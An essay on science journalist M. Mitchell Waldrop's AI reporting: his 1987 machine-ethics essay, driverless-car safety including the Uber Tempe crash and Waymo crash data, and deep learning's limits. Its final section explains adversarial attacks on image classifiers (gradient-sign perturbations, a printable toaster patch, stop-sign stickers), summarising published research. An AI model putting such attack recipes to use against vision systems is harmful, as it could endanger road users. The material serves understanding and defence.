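# M. Mitchell Waldrop's reporting on driverless cars and the limits of deep learning

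## Waldrop's career and his 1987 essay on values in machines

M. Mitchell Waldrop (born 1947) is an American science journalist and author who trained as a physicist. In his 1987 essay "A Question of Responsibility", he argued that intelligent machines embody values whether or not anyone intends them to. He called for a new field, machine ethics, to work out what those values should be. He returned to artificial intelligence (AI) as a reporter with a feature on driverless cars for the journal *Nature* in 2015 and one on the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most present-day AI, for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2019.

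The publisher Open Road Media outlines Waldrop's career in its biography *M. Mitchell Waldrop*. He earned a doctorate in particle physics in 1975 and a master's in journalism in 1977, both at the University of Wisconsin. After a few years at *Chemical and Engineering News*, he was a senior writer at *Science* from 1980 to 1991, covering AI, physics, astronomy, neuroscience and other subjects. He then freelanced, apart from a period in media affairs at the US National Science Foundation. In 2008 he joined *Nature*, first as editor of its editorial page and then as a features editor, and he left in 2016 to freelance again. He was therefore on *Nature*'s staff when it published the driverless-car feature, and a freelancer when PNAS published the one on deep learning.

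The essay comes from Waldrop's book *Man-Made Minds* (1987), a survey of AI for general readers. The book appeared when people still argued over whether AI was possible at all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for *The Scientist* of *Man-Made Minds* and one other book, David King wondered whether software sold as AI should carry a label warning that its scientific basis might not exist. Waldrop later wrote *Complexity* (1992), which follows the scientists of the Santa Fe Institute, and *The Dream Machine* (2001), a history of computing.

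### What Waldrop told AI researchers in 1984

The best evidence of Waldrop's own opinions before the essay is a talk he gave in Austin, Texas, in 1984, at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He represented the press on a panel there, and *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened the session by saying he worried that business and the military expected too much of AI. He feared that disappointment might bring on an "AI Winter", in which funding would disappear and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

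Waldrop talked mostly about fear. Earlier that week he had been at a seminar in New York State that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov organised every year. It was probably his first, since a reference-book entry, *Waldrop, M(orris) Mitchell*, lists the Asimov seminars among his activities from 1984 to 1991. Participants from all walks of life were asked to spend several days writing a "human impact statement" for AI, with help from experts including Waldrop and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The participants barely distinguished AI from computers in general. They were most excited about education, then about what AI might reveal about how people think, and were vaguer about medicine. Waldrop noticed that their priorities were roughly the reverse of AI researchers' priorities.

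The anxieties were as strong as the hopes, and he named them after well-known stories. People with the "1984" anxiety feared that computers would erode privacy and freedom, and asked who would write the programs that taught their children. Those with the "Frankenstein" anxiety feared being replaced and losing their jobs. The "Modern Times" anxiety, named after the Chaplin film, was the fear of becoming a cog in a society run by "rigid, brittle machines".

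With that last phrase, Waldrop was describing other people's fears in 1984 rather than making his own criticism. Brittleness later became a standard charge against AI, and it comes up again in his 2019 feature. His own position in 1984 has to be inferred from the rest of the talk. He called the fears and expectations "not groundless". Later, speaking for himself, he said that computers and even AI programs can be made rigid and constraining, and he closed by saying that they can also be made extremely flexible and personal. On this view, whether a machine is rigid depends on how people build it.

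Waldrop asked his audience to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He argued that AI researchers could not blame factory job losses on robots rather than AI, since they were designing the robots' vision systems. Programs that gave expert advice would also put some professionals out of work, at least for a time. Governments and credit card companies could use large databases to harass people, and a language program could conceivably listen in on telephone calls. He thought that if society expected physicists to worry about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, it could reasonably expect AI researchers to worry about the human impact of their work. He wanted the profession to think soberly, without anyone "crying 'chicken little'", and to take some kind of position, though he left open what it should be.

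The rest of the session dealt mainly with funding, business and the training of researchers. Roger Schank, another Yale computer scientist, dismissed the press as irrelevant and said the opinion to worry about was big business's. Waldrop was fairly relaxed about hype. He told an audience member who complained of sensational journalism that it would pass, and that the lay people he met had grand but hazy ideas of AI and rather low expectations of any particular program. At the seminar he had needed to raise their hopes. He also teased the researchers for assuming that everyone outside their field was inflexible and incapable of learning, much like a computer.

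Waldrop's view of the technology was mixed rather than hostile, and it has remained so. On his website, he describes information technologies as making society freer and more open than ever, and also more divided and dangerous.

### The argument of "A Question of Responsibility"

The essay appeared less than three years after the panel in *AI Magazine*, which had published the panel's transcript. It ran in the spring 1987 issue (Vol. 8, No. 1), and its readers were largely the people Waldrop had addressed in Austin.

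Waldrop begins with Asimov, who in 1940 was a young writer tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker. Asimov started to write about robots as engineering products, with safeguards built into their brains like the guard on a power tool. These safeguards were his three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, as long as doing so doesn't conflict with the other two laws. The order of the laws settles in advance which one takes priority when two conflict. Waldrop admires the move from myth to engineering, but he warns that what seems rational to an engineer is not always wise.

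Waldrop's central claim is that "intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions, and purposes", whether or not their programmers consciously intend it. On a modest reading, this means that a program's behaviour reflects choices somebody made, perhaps without noticing. The philosopher James Moor later gave the example of a program that compares dates and stores each year as two digits. Its programmers assumed that every year began with 19, which did no harm until 2000, when it could do a great deal. Moor called such a machine an ethical impact agent, and it need not be intelligent. On a more ambitious reading, the machine itself reasons from goals, weighs them against each other and acts on the result. Moor called a machine that can make ethical decisions in this way an explicit ethical agent.

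The modest claim is very hard to deny, and it is enough to support Waldrop's next one, that the more intelligent machines become, the more pressing it is to think "carefully and explicitly" about the values inside them. A fixed program makes more or less the choices its programmers foresaw, but a more capable one will run into situations they did not foresee, and whatever it uses to rank outcomes will decide those cases too. Waldrop concludes that "perhaps" we need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Later writers on the subject credit him with coining the term "machine ethics".

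The conclusion does not strictly follow. Someone could grant that every machine has values built in and still prefer to deal with the problem from outside, by testing what machines do or by making their manufacturers liable for damage. Waldrop needs a reason to think that values can be designed, so he turns to Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist who had built what he called models of subjective understanding. Hierarchies of goals, ranked by importance, steered the reasoning of Carbonell's programs. His best-known program interpreted political events as an American conservative or an American liberal might, depending on which hierarchy it was using. Suppose that one hierarchy ranks containing the Soviet Union above avoiding war and another reverses the order. Given the same arms treaty and the same facts, the program will interpret the treaty as a danger under the first hierarchy and an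 opportunity under the second.

Waldrop saw in this "a glimmer" of how a computer might make ethical choices. A hierarchy that can hold political aims can presumably hold ethical ones too. But he cautioned that the hard part would be "formulating precisely what those concepts ought to be". Asimov's first law shows the difficulty. To obey it, a program needs a test for harm that gives an answer in every case, including a surgeon's incision, an unwelcome truth, and a dangerous sport that an adult has freely chosen. Carbonell's method provides a place to put the concept of harm and a rule for what happens when it conflicts with something else, but it doesn't define harm.

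Waldrop still thought the attempt worth making, less for safety than because it might help people understand themselves. Trying to build intelligence had forced researchers to ask what intelligence is, and he expected that trying to build ethical machines would force people to re-examine right and wrong. Religion and philosophy had studied such questions for millennia, but a computer, which he called "the proverbial Martian", starts with no knowledge of human beings, so people would have to explain everything to it.

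Twenty years passed before Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, made the case in the same magazine for the field Waldrop had asked for. They insisted that ethics needs specialists as much as computing does, since making moral decisions every day does not make anyone an expert on them. They also showed that, in a narrow domain, a program could extract an ethical principle from examples of ethical judgments. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested something similar in 1982: a machine given many examples of behaviour that people called ethical could form its own general theory. This would at least partly avoid the problem of definition, but it depends on machines that learn.

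### Programs written by hand and networks trained on examples

The commercial AI of the mid-1980s consisted largely of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. A rule for checking computer orders might add a controller to any order that included a disk drive but no controller for it. People wrote the rules one at a time after questioning the specialist. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, who was also on the 1984 panel, called this analysis very hard to teach, and complained of a belief that progress simply meant writing more, such as 30,000 rules or 50,000 of the data structures called frames. The analysis did, however, produce rules that people could read. McDermott and colleagues record his remark that a company might finish its analysis and find that it could state the whole thing in eighteen rules and didn't need an expert system. Carbonell's goal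 hierarchies were also readable, because anyone could see what the program valued most by looking at the top of the list.

A neural network stores what it has learned in a different form. It is a program made of simple units in layers. *Advancing Computational Toxicology by Interpretable Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which input units connect to one or more "hidden" layers and these in turn to an output layer, with a number called a weight on every connection. For a photograph the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel, and the outputs a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Each unit multiplies the values x that reach it by the weights w, adds them up with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

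y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The program takes an example with a known answer, computes its output, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A single unit, without f and b, shows the arithmetic. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.4 and −0.2, the output is 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.7 too low. A common rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, times the input on that connection. The weights become 0.47 and −0.165, and the output rises to about 0.39, which is closer to 1. Training repeats this over a great many examples and, in a large network, over millions or billions of weights. In a network with many layers, the program also has to work out how much each weight deep inside contributed to the error in the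 output. The standard solution, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the network one layer at a time.

Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Bart and Hegdé (2019), in *Deep Learning in Biological, Computer, and Neuromorphic Systems*, define it by the statistical representations a machine learns of its input, which they contrast with algorithms written for a particular task. MIT Technology Review (2017) traced the boom of the 2010s to a mid-1980s publication, from around the time of Waldrop's essay, that showed how to train a network with many layers. The method was slow to catch on. The cognitive scientist Brad Wyble, in *Hopfield and Hinton’s neural network revolution and the future of AI* (2024), remembers the early 1990s, when he entered college, as a low point for interest in trained networks, and he tuned his own models by hand.

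The change makes it much harder to know what values a machine contains. A trained network has no list of goals to consult. Its makers choose the training examples and the measure of error, and any preferences the network has are spread across its weights, where no one can simply read them off.

### The reporter and the people he quotes

Unlike the essay and the panel talk, Waldrop's two later pieces on AI are news features, long articles in the magazine pages of a scientific journal. The reporter reads existing research, interviews the people who did it and some who doubt it, and writes an account for readers from other fields.

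A quotation in such an article is good evidence of the speaker's views but poor evidence of the reporter's, because part of a reporter's job is to quote people they disagree with. The people quoted also have their own purposes. Waldrop knew this, and in 1984 he advised researchers to decide what message they wanted to get across before a reporter contacted them, and to treat the interview as an opportunity rather than an interruption.

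As a reporter, Waldrop decides whom to call, which objections to include and who gets the last word, and those decisions show what he thought important. He is more responsible for the sentences he doesn't quote or attribute to anyone, though in a feature even these often condense what several experts told him. In the 1987 essay, by contrast, he argues a case in his own name.

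## The 2015 Nature feature on driverless cars and the record since

*Nature* published Waldrop's *Autonomous vehicles*, a four-page feature subtitled "No drivers required", on 5 February 2015. This account is based on the article's library catalogue record. According to the record's one-sentence summary, automation was one of the hottest topics in transport research and "could yield completely driverless cars in less than a decade". Magazine editors often write such summaries, so the sentence is weak evidence of what Waldrop himself expected.

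The forecast's deadline was February 2025. Whether it came true depends on whether "completely driverless" means a car that needs no driver within one city or one that needs no driver anywhere.

### Levels of automation and the handover problem

Engineers distinguish these two ideas using a scale from SAE International, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 0 car has no automation. A Level 1 car handles one task, such as keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. A Level 2 car combines several, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback within specified places and conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself in all conditions.

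The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is bigger than the numbering suggests, because every level below 4 relies on a person in an emergency. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *Scientific American*'s *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (2016) that a Level 3 car has to regain the attention of a driver who has been watching the scenery or has fallen asleep. Some carmakers had told him this was so hard that they would not attempt Level 3.

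Better technology can make the problem worse. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and miss more of them when failures are rare. A car that makes a mistake once a month, rather than every ten minutes, gives its driver almost no reason to look up. The driver also has very little time to look up, work out what is happening and act, because a car at 44 mph covers about 65 feet every second.

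### Doubts at the time

Thirteen days after Waldrop's feature, the writer Nicholas Carr attacked the general excitement in *The hype over driverless cars* (2015). Ford's chief executive had just made headlines by predicting "fully autonomous vehicles" by the end of the decade. Carr pointed out that Ford's top engineer had qualified the prediction, saying that full automation would work only where there were detailed maps and good conditions for the sensors. Carr reported that many engineers thought a completely autonomous car was decades away, and that some thought it might never come without an expensive rebuilding of the roads. He also warned that partial automation could make driving more dangerous by lulling people into trusting the computer.

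Shladover expected Level 4 cars within ten years, but he thought cars that could drive in every situation would arrive in 2075 or not much sooner. He reasoned partly that human drivers are better than their reputation. In the United States in 2011, a fatal crash happened about once every 3.3 million hours of driving, and a crash with injuries about once every 64,000 hours. To show that a machine was at least as good, testers would have to drive it for hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions.

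The sceptics disagreed with the forecast in *Nature* mainly about Level 5. Shladover's timetable for Level 4 was close to the forecast's.

### The forecast at its deadline

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, came closest to fulfilling the forecast. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, Waymo's driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited service in Austin in 2024. Waymo (2023) marked its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in February 2023, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted 7.14 million through the end of that October. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025,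 two months after the forecast's deadline.

The forecast came true on the narrow reading, more than four years before its deadline. It failed on the broad reading and would still fail today, since the IIHS noted in July 2026 that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist. The narrow reading fits the words better, because a taxi with an empty driver's seat is completely driverless in the plain sense, even if it can get information from a remote human in confusing situations. The broad reading is probably closer to what people pictured in 2015. The word "could" makes the forecast hard to fault on either reading.

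Shladover was right that Level 4 would arrive, but he expected it in parking garages, on campuses and, most widely, in private cars on selected stretches of freeway. It arrived instead in taxis on ordinary city streets, among the pedestrians he had listed as an enormous problem for computers. The taxis began driving on freeways later, and Waymo still has too few freeway miles to publish a comparison with human drivers.

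### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system. It could drive itself along routes that Uber had mapped, but it relied on an employee at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its main sensors were radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

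| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
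| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected the woman in good time, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or settled on any other label. She was walking a bicycle across a street at night, and nobody had tampered with the scene, as researchers have done with road signs.

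The wrong labels mattered so much because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without those positions it could not calculate a speed or direction, so it treated unknown objects as stationary and generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, however the software classified her. Even the right label might not have been enough immediately, because the software did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk and could predict such a path only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

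The braking rules were a separate design problem. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then waited one second before acting, to rule out a false alarm or give the operator time to step in, but it did not alert the operator. After that, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely within its limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

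A rough calculation shows what this meant. When the emergency began, the car was doing about 19 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The car could not have stopped in time, but full braking at the permitted force from that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. Uber's separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented most of that reduction.

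Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. This decision required a judgement about which mistake is worse, an example of the built-in values Waldrop wrote about in 1987. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

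The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

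The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators or guard against their complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, the kind of experience that leads people to stop watching. The other contributing factors the NTSB cited were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

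Uber's repairs indicate which failures mattered. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked even if it could only soften an impact. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. Most of these changes would have helped even if the software had still mislabelled the pedestrian. The Tempe crash is therefore better evidence of Uber's failure to plan for the limits of machine perception than of the limits themselves.

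### Crash rates in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published crash rates per million miles are far below its estimates for human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
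| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. Companies have to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the counts. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

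The IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure of 82 per cent.

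The IIHS and Waymo differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, the IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. They count different types of crashes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting gives San Francisco a particularly high human crash rate for comparison. The overall reduction in crashes looks well supported, but the exact percentage for any one city depends heavily on the benchmark.

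ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* raises another objection, that the average human driver may be in an old car with no modern safety equipment. This matters, but probably not enough to reverse the result. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

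Waymo concedes, however, that it has not driven far enough to judge its record on deaths. Shladover's figure of one fatal crash in 3.3 million hours is about one in 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph. At that rate, human drivers would have had between two and three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have roughly a one in fifteen chance of having none.

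### Is the reliability problem solved?

There is now a strong case that Waymo's driverless cars are largely safer than human drivers in ordinary city driving. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, the kind of crash that happened in Tempe, where human drivers would have had about 93. It also reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted by ArenaEV, thinks the cars have driven enough miles to compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers, and that similar results across cities make the comparisons more believable.

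The case against driverless cars rests mostly on unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo carried out a recall of 3,067 vehicles by updating their software, because of how they behaved around school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's cars slowing or stopping, then sometimes driving on while the lights were still flashing. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

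Waymo said it had finished the update by 17 November 2025. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after Waymo had announced software changes, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

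Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, covering more than 3,800 robotaxis that might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Some had already driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

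Crash rates are a poor measure of faults like these, because a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. A gap in Waymo's software can also affect thousands of cars at once, while a careless human driver endangers one street at a time. The good crash figures are only for Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The IIHS considers current data collection too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

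The reliability problem is largely solved for common hazards on the streets where Waymo operates, but not for rare ones. A May 2026 recall over flooding shows how a Level 4 operator can work around a rare hazard. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While engineers worked on a permanent repair, Waymo updated its maps and told NHTSA that it had tightened the weather limits on its service. A taxi company can sensibly keep its cars away from a hazard they cannot yet handle, but a car that could drive anywhere would not have that option.

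## Adversarial examples and the banana that a network called a toaster

PNAS published Waldrop's news feature "What are the limits of deep learning?" on 22 January 2019. It opens with a photograph of a big, ripe banana that a deep-learning system identifies as a toaster. The system had learned from several thousand photographs of bananas, slugs, snails and similar-looking things, but a small fluorescent sticker in one corner of the picture changed its answer. The blog post *On the Limits of Deep Learning* (2019) reprints the passage at length.

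An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a trained network misreads it. Waldrop writes that the banana shows how far AI has to go before it "remotely approaches human capabilities". Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of deep learning, at first thought adversarial examples were "just an annoyance", but came to find them "probably quite profound", a sign that "we're doing something wrong". Waldrop adds that many people in AI agree, then turns to complaints about data, opacity and common sense.

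The feature also mentions driverless cars, whose "well-publicized mishaps" had raised concerns about deep learning. The link to the banana is loose, since nobody had tampered with the scene in a crash like the one in Tempe. People find adversarial examples by deliberately searching for mistakes, so an example shows that a mistake is possible but is very weak evidence of how often a car will make one.

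### How tiny changes add up

In an older and stranger form of the attack, the change is too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers for the colours of its pixels, and J is the loss, which measures the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss would change if each number in the picture rose slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient too, but the attack changes the picture rather than the weights.

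A linear score, which is just a weighted sum of the inputs, shows why this works. To raise the score, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way. The total shift is ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score shifts by

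150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

Suppose a logistic function, a common choice, then converts the score into a probability. A score of −5 gives a probability of 0.7 per cent, and adding 10.5 to the score raises the probability to 99.6 per cent. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because the changes it causes mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01, random steps of 0.007 up or down would typically shift the score by only about 0.03.

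The value 0.007 comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. On the scale used by GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, it was the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Changes of that size were enough to make GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear scores, but that part of their explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more often along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what a nearly linear network should do. The sum above still shows how many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

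### The toaster sticker

The banana example comes from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), in which Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google stopped trying to hide the change. They wanted a sticker that anyone could print and use without knowing the scene, lighting or camera angle.

To make it, they pasted a patch into a training photograph at a random position, size and rotation, and computed the probability that a network gave to "toaster". They then adjusted the colours of the patch slightly to raise that probability, and repeated the process over many photographs. In symbols, they looked for the patch p that maximises the average of

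log Pr(toaster | photograph with p pasted in)

over photographs, positions, sizes and angles. Averaging over so many backgrounds forces the patch to work without help from any particular one.

Brown and colleagues ran their main test on five well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one patch against all five networks and tested it on the same five. They trained another against a single network, and a third against four networks before testing it on the fifth, which imitates an attacker who has no access to the target. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images. They plot success rates against patch size without giving a single overall figure, but they found the trained patches far more effective than the picture of a toaster.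 A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

Waldrop describes the sticker as digitally pasted into the picture, which fits this test. In the banana demonstration, however, the team printed the sticker and put it on the table. A network called VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97 per cent confidence before the sticker was added, and as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence afterwards. VGG16 was one of the five networks the team had trained the sticker against, so this was close to the best case for an attacker. The sticker had some effect on another company's phone app, but only if it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

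The team partly blamed the task. An ImageNet classifier has to give the whole picture one label, even if it contains several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. The sticker is more conspicuous than any real object. The team expected a detector, which finds and labels each object separately, to call the sticker a toaster and label the other objects as usual.

### Stickers on a stop sign

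Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to stop signs. They photographed the signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and added artificial variations. They then searched for a single pattern of black and white stickers that would make a classifier read "Speed Limit 45" in all these conditions. The stickers had to fit within the sign, use colours that a printer could reproduce, and look like the graffiti that drivers ignore.

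In the laboratory the stickers worked from all 15 camera positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. In video from a moving car they worked in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames, while the classifier read an unaltered sign correctly every time. A car would probably combine the results from several frames before acting, but at that rate the combined result would usually have been wrong too. Some of the laboratory results were close, but still wrong. From one position the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37 per cent and "Stop" 31 per cent.

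This was still far from an attack on a driverless car. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and had full access to the weights. The classifier in these tests distinguished only 17 types of sign. They drove straight towards the sign at no more than 20 mph, using a smartphone as the camera, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With rougher cropping, the average rate at which the classifier gave the intended wrong answer fell to 70 per cent, although it gave some wrong answer 90 per cent of the time.

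A real car also has to find the sign before it can read it. According to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), the altered signs did not fool the detectors then in common use. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool them.

### What the networks had learned

A few months after Waldrop's article appeared, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presented evidence against one possible meaning of Hinton's "something wrong", which is that networks pick up meaningless accidents in their training data and attackers exploit them.

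The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one very slightly so that a trained network would put it in another class, chosen at random. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this apparently mislabelled collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

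In a harder version, they moved every picture in a class to the same wrong class, so everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like in photographs. This would also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, since both are likely to have learned the same patterns.

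Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge some of the result's limits. Another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns, so the patterns cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes how useful the patterns are, and proposes judging them by whether they help under several training methods. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as glitches.

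If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network did what its makers trained it to do. They rewarded only accuracy, so it used any pattern that improved accuracy, whether or not a person could see it. Hinton's remark still holds up fairly well if the stress falls on "we", because on this account the fault lies in what people train networks to do. Ilyas and colleagues think people should fix this by building human assumptions about what counts as similar into the training.

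A second finding from 2019 makes the networks seem less alien. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people odd patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to guess its answer. Given a choice between the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's 74 per cent of the time. Zhou and Firestone also remark that the famous sticker looks quite like a toaster. Unlike a person, a classifier has no way to distinguish looking like a toaster from being one.

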